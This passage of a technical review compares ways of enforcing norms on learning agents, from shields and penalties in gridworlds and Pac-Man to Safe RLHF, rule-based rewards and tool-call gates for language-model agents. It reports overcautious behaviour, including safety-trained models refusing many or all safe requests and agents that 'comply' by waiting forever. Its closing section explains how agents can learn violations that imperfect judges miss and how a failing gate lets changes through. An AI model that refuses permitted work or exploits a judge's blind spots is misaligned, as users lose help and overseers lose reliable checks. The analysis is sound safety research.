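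Updating the shield more often didn't reliably help. In antlion, updates every 250 episodes produced an average reward of −10.74 and violations in 9.7% of episodes. With updates every 1,500 episodes, the reward was 6.17 and the violation rate was 3.7%. In gravity, the more frequent updates produced no violations but a reward of −2.32, while the slower schedule produced a reward of 11.02 and a violation rate of 3.5%. An update can change which actions the agent may take. In three of the five environments, rewards fell after the first update and recovered as the agent adapted.

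### Abrupt and graded penalties

The shape of a penalty also affects how well an agent learns. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that get part of their reward from a learned model, which rewards states resembling those in demonstrations. To add a norm, their software searches for highly rewarded states that break it and places a "patch" around each one. The reward then becomes

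r = r₀ − λS, but never less than 0

where r₀ is the original reward from the model, λ is the enforcement weight, and S lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks with distance from the patches. The alternative is to check the rule at every step and reduce the reward whenever the agent breaks it, either abruptly or in proportion to the breach. The paper describes the abrupt version as "hard" enforcement, but neither version blocks an action. Both are penalties in the broad sense.

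The first experiment put eight simulated four-legged robots in narrow corridors with two-way traffic. Separate norms required them to keep away from walls, stay near a demonstrated route, keep to the right, and keep their distance from one another. The researchers trained the robots for 300 episodes at each of several enforcement weights, with eight runs per setting.

At one weight, the robots kept to the right 96% of the time, compared with 55% without enforcement, but none of the eight runs reached a 50% success rate at the task. Larger weights slowed learning for this norm and the ones about walls and the route. The norm that robots keep their distance had the opposite effect at moderate weights, raising success from 82% to 90%. Malomgré and Simoens suggest that fewer collisions gave each robot a more stable environment to learn in.

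Because a larger penalty weight can reduce both violations and task success, the fairest comparison is between methods with equal violation rates. One study compared how much of the task robots completed at the same collision rate.

| Method | Throughput at 0.90 collisions per robot | Throughput at 0.60 collisions per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 3.83 | 3.62 |
| Graded penalty | 3.63 | 3.29 |
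| Abrupt penalty | 3.03 | 2.87 |

Patches did best here, and the graded penalty did better than the abrupt one. The abrupt penalty had the lowest collision rate in the experiment, 0.21 per robot, but throughput fell to 1.87.

The second experiment used a simulated four-legged robot that earned a reward of 10 for each checkpoint it passed. The norms limited its speed, its tilt and the speed of its hip joints. The demonstrations often exceeded these limits.

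| Method | Return | Rate of violations |
|---|---|---|
| No norm | 2.89 | 88.4% |
| Patches | 5.22 | 80.2% |
| Graded penalty | 1.72 | 1.6% |
| Abrupt penalty | 0.20 | 1.9% |

With the abrupt penalty, the robot barely moved, much like the agents in NormGym that complied by waiting. The graded penalty led to no more violations than the abrupt one and more than eight times the return. Patches improved the return but did little to enforce the norms. These results are provisional because most runs stopped about halfway through the planned training. The graded and abrupt penalties also applied to states outside the range of the demonstrations, which may explain some of their effect on the return.

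### The Pac-Man comparison

Neufeld and colleagues' 2026 paper on deep reinforcement learning provides the most direct comparison under an explicit norm. It compares their penalty agents with published results for two planning methods: policy fixes, which override a trained agent's actions, and OFTEN-DEEPRL, which uses plans during training.

| Method | Vegan: violations per game | Vegan: games won | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: violations per game | Vegetarian: games won | Vegetarian: score |
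|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties, PPO | 0.005 | 89% | 839 | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| Penalties, deep Q-network | 0.009 | 93% | 869 | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 89% | 825 | 0.03 | 88% | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 88% | 793 | 0.05 | 74% | 900 |

Under the vegan norm, the two penalty agents ate five and nine ghosts per 1,000 games, compared with 60 for OFTEN-DEEPRL and 190 for policy fixes. So an agent that is free to break a norm can break it less often than one whose actions a planner corrects. The results were less clear under the vegetarian norm, where PPO still had the fewest violations but OFTEN-DEEPRL had fewer than the deep Q-network.

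The table doesn't show which approach is better, partly because the training budgets differed. The penalty agents learned from more game steps than the others. For the vegan norm, they trained for 2.5 million steps with the deep Q-network and 5 million with PPO. Finding a suitable vegan penalty required training another 500 agents, which at 2.5 million steps each adds 1.25 billion steps. The planning methods needed fewer steps, but each step took much longer. Unlike the penalty agents, they also needed a model of the game.

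Results from different mazes are not comparable either. In earlier work, the normative supervisor allowed 0.02 to 0.04 violations of the vegan norm per game, but in a larger maze where Pac-Man can avoid ghosts more easily. Adam and Eiter's policy fixes allowed only 0.02 per game in that maze, about a tenth of their figure in the table. The learning agents also differed, so the maze may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is as large as many of the differences between methods.

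The table also covers only trained agents. A penalty agent has to eat some ghosts during training to learn not to, and an agent that gets a policy fix has usually trained before the norm existed. A method that filters actions from the start could commit far fewer violations during training.

The amount of experience a penalty agent needs also depends on the norm. In preliminary tests with the deep Q-network, 2.5 million steps were enough for the vegan norm, while the vegetarian norm benefited from 5 or 10 million. A norm requiring Pac-Man to eat a ghost before a deadline took 10 million steps with PPO and 20 million with the deep Q-network. When this norm conflicted with the vegan one, PPO needed 20 million steps, and the deep Q-network did much worse even with that many. A planner doesn't have to learn a norm by trial and error, but the two planners compared here handle only maintenance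 norms, which apply at every step.

### Which action should get the credit?

If a shield replaces an agent's action but the reward is credited to the action the agent proposed, the agent can keep proposing the blocked action forever, as the delivery robot did when the shield sent it along the compliant route. But if the shield makes the robot wait instead, proposing the short route is worth 0.9 × 5.90 = 5.31, so the robot learns to prefer the compliant route. Pranger and Könighofer leave the choice of replacement to the designer, who might use the least risky action, the safe action with the highest Q-value, or a fixed action such as braking. They warn that correcting actions after the agent has chosen them can bias learning.

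For Q-learning, crediting the executed action solves the problem, because the update estimates what follows an action in a given state, whether the agent or the shield chose that action. Brorholt and colleagues' agents learn this way.

Methods such as PPO need more care, because they adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Huang and Ontañón give an example with four equally likely actions, of which a mask blocks the third. The probabilities of the other three rise from 25% to 33%. Suppose the agent takes the first action and its return is 1. An update can use either set of probabilities, and the resulting changes to the actions' scores are proportional to these numbers:

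| Probabilities used in the update | First action | Second action | Blocked action | Fourth action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Without the mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Huang and Ontañón prove that the update with the mask is correct for the policy the agent follows. The update without the mask makes the blocked action less attractive when the return is positive and more attractive when it is negative, so what the agent learns about that action depends on how well the permitted ones turn out.

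In the strategy game, agents trained with the incorrect update did well on the smaller maps. On the smallest, they reached a return of 60 because they learned to fetch extra resources from the other side. But on the largest map, they needed 49% of the training time to reach a return of 40, compared with 18% for agents trained with the correct update. Their policies also changed much more from one update to the next, which could cause problems in harder tasks.

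### Removing the shield after training

An agent that could only choose permitted actions has no experience of the others. If the delivery robot's Q-values all started at 0, the short route still has a value of 0 after training, while the compliant route has 5.90, so the robot continues to comply if someone removes the shield. But designers sometimes set high initial Q-values to encourage exploration. If the values started at 10, the short route still has a value of 10, and the robot goes through the room on its first delivery without the shield. In a neural network, the value of a blocked action can also drift as the network learns about other actions.

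Huang and Ontañón tested this by removing the mask from agents that had trained with it. The last column counts commands to squares without a valid unit, in games of up to 200 steps.

| Map | Return with the mask | Return without the mask | Invalid commands per game without the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

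The agents still harvested resources without the mask, and on the three larger maps they did far better than agents trained with penalties. But on the smallest map, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 earned a higher return and issued almost no invalid commands. On the two largest maps, at least three quarters of the unmasked agents' commands were invalid. An invalid command only wastes a turn in this game, but if each one had broken a norm, these agents would have been unacceptable despite their returns.

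The danger is greater if the agent keeps learning. Without a shield or a penalty, the delivery robot will eventually try the short route at random, find that it is worth 8.10 and switch to it. A robot trained with a penalty would also switch if the designer removed the penalty and let it keep learning. If learning stops at the end of training, the penalised robot has at least learned to avoid the room.

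A designer who expects to remove a shield can discourage blocked actions during training, either by penalizing the agent for choosing them, as Alshiekh and colleagues do, or by setting their Q-values to 0, as RECREG does. Both methods work only in states the agent visits during training, so it may still choose a forbidden action if it later reaches an unfamiliar state.

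## Do the differences hold for language models trained by reinforcement learning?

For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is an answer or a call to a tool such as a payment service, and the policy is the model itself. Few conversations repeat word for word, so the model is almost always in an unfamiliar state. Nobody can list every answer that breaks a norm such as "do not help with crimes", so a trained classifier or another language model has to judge each answer. There is also no exact model of how users and websites will react that software could use to compute a shield. Designers can still use penalties, caps and filters, but many of them now depend on a judge that makes mistakes.

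### Moral penalties in text games

Researchers first studied this problem in text games, where the player types commands and reads what happens. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Jiminy Cricket benchmark, a set of 25 adventure games from the 1980s with annotated source code. The software reports every immoral action and grades its severity from 1 to 3. The games often reward such actions. In expert playthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

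In their agent, the language model GPT-2 proposed commands, and a network trained by Q-learning chose among them. A second language model judged whether each command was immoral. The researchers compared two ways of using its verdicts. One was an ordinary penalty, which took 0.5 off the reward for an immoral action. The other, called policy shaping, lowered the action's Q-value when the agent made its choice:

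Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 if the judge flags action a, and Q(s, a) otherwise

In these games, 10 was large enough to work almost like a ban.

If the delivery robot's reward includes a penalty of 3 for entering the forbidden room, the robot learns that setting off on the short route is worth 5.40, so it takes the compliant route, which is worth 5.90. Policy shaping instead subtracts 10 from the value of stepping into the room, and only when the robot is choosing that step. Setting off on the short route still has a Q-value of 8.10, so the robot takes it. Once outside the door, it has no other action, so it goes in. Policy shaping therefore suits situations where the agent can still refuse when the immoral action comes up.

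In the table below, "immorality" is the total severity of the agent's harmful actions towards others in an episode. The perfect judge used the annotations themselves.

| Method | Judge | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | – | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty | Learned | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping | Learned | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty | Perfect | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping | Perfect | 0.13 | 3.52% |

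With the learned judge, policy shaping did slightly better than the penalty, and with the perfect judge it did much better. The researchers tested only one size of penalty, so a larger one might have narrowed the gap. The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of method. The learned judge answered only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly, and its input included the command but not the situation around it. An advantage of the penalty is that it can take an action's consequences into account.

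These agents were poor players, and two of the 25 games account for half of the improvement from policy shaping with the learned judge. A larger benchmark from 2023, MACHIAVELLI, has 134 text games with more than half a million scenes. Its "artificial conscience" lowers the Q-values of harmful actions during training. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach on ten of the games with its own method, which leaves training unchanged and afterwards mixes the agent's action probabilities with those of a classifier. Points are a percentage of the maximum, and the other figures are relative to an agent that acts at random.

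| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Classifier after training, weight 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Classifier after training, weight 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

The conscience removed most of the extra violations, and the agent lost only 7% of its points. Adding a classifier after training reduced violations slightly more, but the agent lost at least 47% of its points. The Pac-Man agent had a similar problem when a supervisor blocked moves it had learned to rely on. The comparison slightly understates how well the classifiers worked, because each agent avoided only one kind of violation and the table counts all kinds. With a weight of 1, for example, the score for killing fell to 50, compared with 102 for the conscience.

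### Safe RLHF

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot trains on the reward model's scores. A chatbot can always refuse to answer, much as the delivery robot can wait in the depot.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated helpfulness from harm. Crowdworkers ranked answers once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness, and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The other data trained a cost model, which gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. The researchers wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0, but reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that, so they capped the average instead:

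maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] + d ≤ 0

The designer can tighten the cap by raising d. A Lagrange multiplier sets the penalty, as it does for other caps. However, this cap limits the average cost rather than the number of violations, so if d is 0, nine answers with a cost of −1 make up for one with a cost of 9.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. After three rounds of training, the share of its answers that people labeled harmful had fallen from 53.1% to 2.5%, and people also found the answers more helpful. Each round added new preference data, so the multiplier accounts for only part of the improvement.

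In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the multiplier with fixed penalty weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two smallest weights increased helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three largest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4, which judged the answers, still found smaller improvements than with the multiplier. The researchers did not test any weights between 2 and 5.

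### A fixed penalty above a limit

Despite such results, *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes fixed, hand-picked weights as common practice in training large models. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also prefer a fixed weight, but they apply it only to the part of the average cost that exceeds the limit:

maximise E[reward] − λ max(0, E[cost] − d)

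Here d is the limit itself. Suppose it is 0.2 entries per delivery for the delivery robot that never slips. Any λ above 2.20 then makes it best to take the short route exactly 20% of the time. The new penalty can single out this mixture, unlike an ordinary fixed penalty, because it applies to the average over many deliveries instead of to each entry. The designer needs only a large enough λ, not an exact one.

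According to Pandit and colleagues' theorem, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute value of a reward. This threshold seems too small by a factor of two when rewards can be negative, because the rewards of two policies can then differ by 2R_max. In practice, the researchers chose a moderate λ by experiment.

Human evaluators compared Pandit and colleagues' method with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. With ties counted as half, they preferred the method's answers 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. But the researchers also replaced the cost model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

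The new judge, a classifier that Pandit and colleagues trained on safety labels alone, may explain much of the improvement. Safe RLHF's cost model also learns from comparisons, which rank one answer as more harmful even when both are safe. Five answers to one prompt provide ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can push a safe answer's score above 0.

On 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model, the new classifier passed 786, of which human experts considered 714 safe. The older cost model passed only 94, of which 86 were safe, so it rejected at least 628 answers that the experts considered safe. Dai and colleagues had found their combined cost model to be about 86% accurate on their own test data. A judge's accuracy on one set of answers may therefore not predict its accuracy on another.

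Training a language model with Lagrange multipliers may settle on a policy that isn't the best. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) explains that for a fixed multiplier, the best policy has an exact formula if every policy is possible. But a neural network can represent only some policies, and the optimisation problem is then no longer concave.

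The training algorithm can also interfere with a penalty, because GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can cancel out the penalty's size. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a separate multiplier for each spending budget to cap how often the agent overspends. It omits GRPO's division because dividing would distort the update.

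### Rules as part of the reward

Instead of asking people to compare answers for safety, developers can score written rules directly. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, did this at OpenAI. They broke their policy into yes-or-no statements such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer criticises the user". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the total reward is

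R = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where the φs are these probabilities and similar features, and the ws are weights. A negative weight works as a penalty.

The designers can fit the weights to example answers instead of guessing them. For each prompt, a language model writes four answers of different quality, such as a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with forbidden content. Software then looks for weights that score each better answer at least one point above each worse one. The weights therefore depend on how much helpfulness reward a violation would earn, just as the robot's break-even penalty depends on what the robot would gain from a violation.

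Human evaluators compared three versions of a large model:

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety comparisons added | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training on human comparisons made the model safest, but the model also refused 15% of safe requests. In an earlier attempt, it had refused every safe request in the test because too few examples in the data ranked such refusals low. Rule-based rewards avoided most refusals of safe requests but allowed some forbidden content.

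Training requires an accurate grader. Average accuracy on the statements rose from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest. Models trained with smaller graders were about as safe as those trained with larger ones but refused more safe requests, so the grader's errors mainly reduced task success.

### Rules checked before each tool call

Agents that use tools do more than write text. They also send payments, delete files and change bookings, and software can check these actions before they happen. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a language for such checks. A rule has three main parts: a trigger, conditions to check, and a response. For example:

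- Trigger: the agent is about to transfer money.
- Check: the recipient is not a family member.
- Enforce: ask the user to confirm.

The software can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action or tell the language model to reconsider. The software checks rules before an action, after a change in the environment and when the agent finishes. A programmer writes each condition as a small function. The function that decides who is a family member has the same role as a counts-as norm.

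Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated household robot. The share of dangerous instructions it carried out fell from as much as 79%, depending on the type of hazard, to zero with the rules, while its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of these hazards, so the test doesn't measure protection against unforeseen ones. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules flagged only 71% of the dangerous actions.

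Some rules are harder to check than others. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) divides them into four classes, which the table illustrates with simple examples.

| What the check needs | Example |
|---|---|
| The present call only | Never delete this folder |
| Facts from earlier in the session | Pay only recipients the user has named |
| The time of earlier events | A confirmation expires after ten minutes |
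| The meaning of free text | Don't insult the customer |

The second and third classes need memory, which an automaton can provide. According to *ActPlane* (2026), ordinary checks on tool calls lack the lasting memory needed to enforce rules such as "run tests before commit". ActPlane keeps labels at the operating-system level for the whole session. The fourth class cannot be checked formally and needs a judge.

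*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) combines formal rules with judges. Language models extract rules from policy documents and translate them into temporal logic. When the agent proposes an action, other models and tools decide which of the relevant facts are true, and software checks the rules against them. Each rule has a learned weight, and the system blocks an action only if its overall safety score is too low. An action can therefore break a rule and still pass, so despite its name, the system isn't a shield in the earlier sense. Chen and colleagues chose soft weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and enforcing them all absolutely could cause many false alarms.

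In tests on recorded sessions, ShieldAgent was correct about 91% of the time and raised false alarms in 4.8% of safe sessions. It took about half a minute per session. When it gave feedback to a working web agent, the share of completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 68% to 81% on a map site and from 23% to 51% on GitLab, a site for software developers. On each of the six sites, between about a fifth and a half of completed tasks still violated a policy. These figures cover only completed tasks, so they don't show whether the checks led the agent to complete fewer tasks.

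Simpler checks can sometimes increase task success. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied an airline's customer-service agent whose tools would carry out any properly formatted request, even if company policy forbade it. They added four "gates", short programs that compare a proposed change with the database and either allow it or reject it with a reason. The benchmark counts a task as successful only if the database is correct at the end, so a forbidden cancellation counts as a failure.

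With the gates, the success rate of the small model GPT-4o mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat of the test produced nearly the same gain. The share of tasks the model completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. For the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran that test only once. The agent could see what to correct from the reasons the gates returned, which may explain some of the improvement.

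The gates varied greatly in quality. One gate blocked 161 cancellations, all of them wrong, but the baggage gate was right in only two of 42 cases. In one task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. Gates didn't help a retail agent whose tools already enforced the policy. Its success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because of a programming error in a gate, though the difference could be due to chance.

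Writing gates by hand takes work, so *NOMOS* (2026) translates written policies into gates automatically and verifies them before use. While the agent runs, these gates rely only on tool results and the user's messages, never on the model's own claims. They run in microseconds without calling a language model.

### Which guarantees survive an unreliable judge?

The theorems about penalties, caps and rankings still hold when a judge makes mistakes, but they apply to what the judge flags rather than to actual violations. Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot, which never slips, and the judge flags 90% of trips through the room and 5% of compliant trips. Training might then lead the robot to enter the room in ways the judge tends to miss, so the last column of the table assumes that the judge flags only half of the trips through the room.

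| Approach | Judge flags 90% of entries | Judge flags 50% of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3 per flag | Never enters | Always enters |
| Cap of 0.2 flags per delivery | Enters on 18% of deliveries | Enters on 33% of deliveries |
| Fewest flags ranked first | Waits forever | Waits forever |
| Filter that blocks flagged trips | Enters on 10% of deliveries | Enters on 50% of deliveries |

The filter's figures assume that the judge checks each trip in advance and that the robot always tries the short route first. The ranking makes the robot wait because even the compliant route sometimes triggers a false alarm. Under the cap, the robot gets 0.2 flags per delivery in both columns, so its record does not show that real violations have nearly doubled.

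False alarms become a larger problem when violations are rare. Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers had an average accuracy of 88.8% and detected 89.6% of violations. But the test data contained only about 100 examples of some kinds of violation, such as killing, among about 20,000 harmless choices. A classifier with those average figures would flag about 90 violations and 2,240 harmless choices. Used as a filter, it would block about 25 harmless choices for every violation.

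*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, a successor to Safe RLHF that replaces the cap on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee. This stronger guarantee still depends on the cost model, so it doesn't cover harmful answers that the model mistakenly gives a low score.

A gate that reads facts from a database can give a firmer guarantee because it doesn't have to interpret text. It blocks every forbidden change of the kind it covers, provided that the rule and the database are correct, every change passes through the gate, and the gate keeps working. In Reddy and colleagues' version, a change is allowed if the gate crashes. For a rule about the meaning of an answer, a developer can only measure how often the judge is wrong, and that error rate may not hold for answers unlike those in the test.
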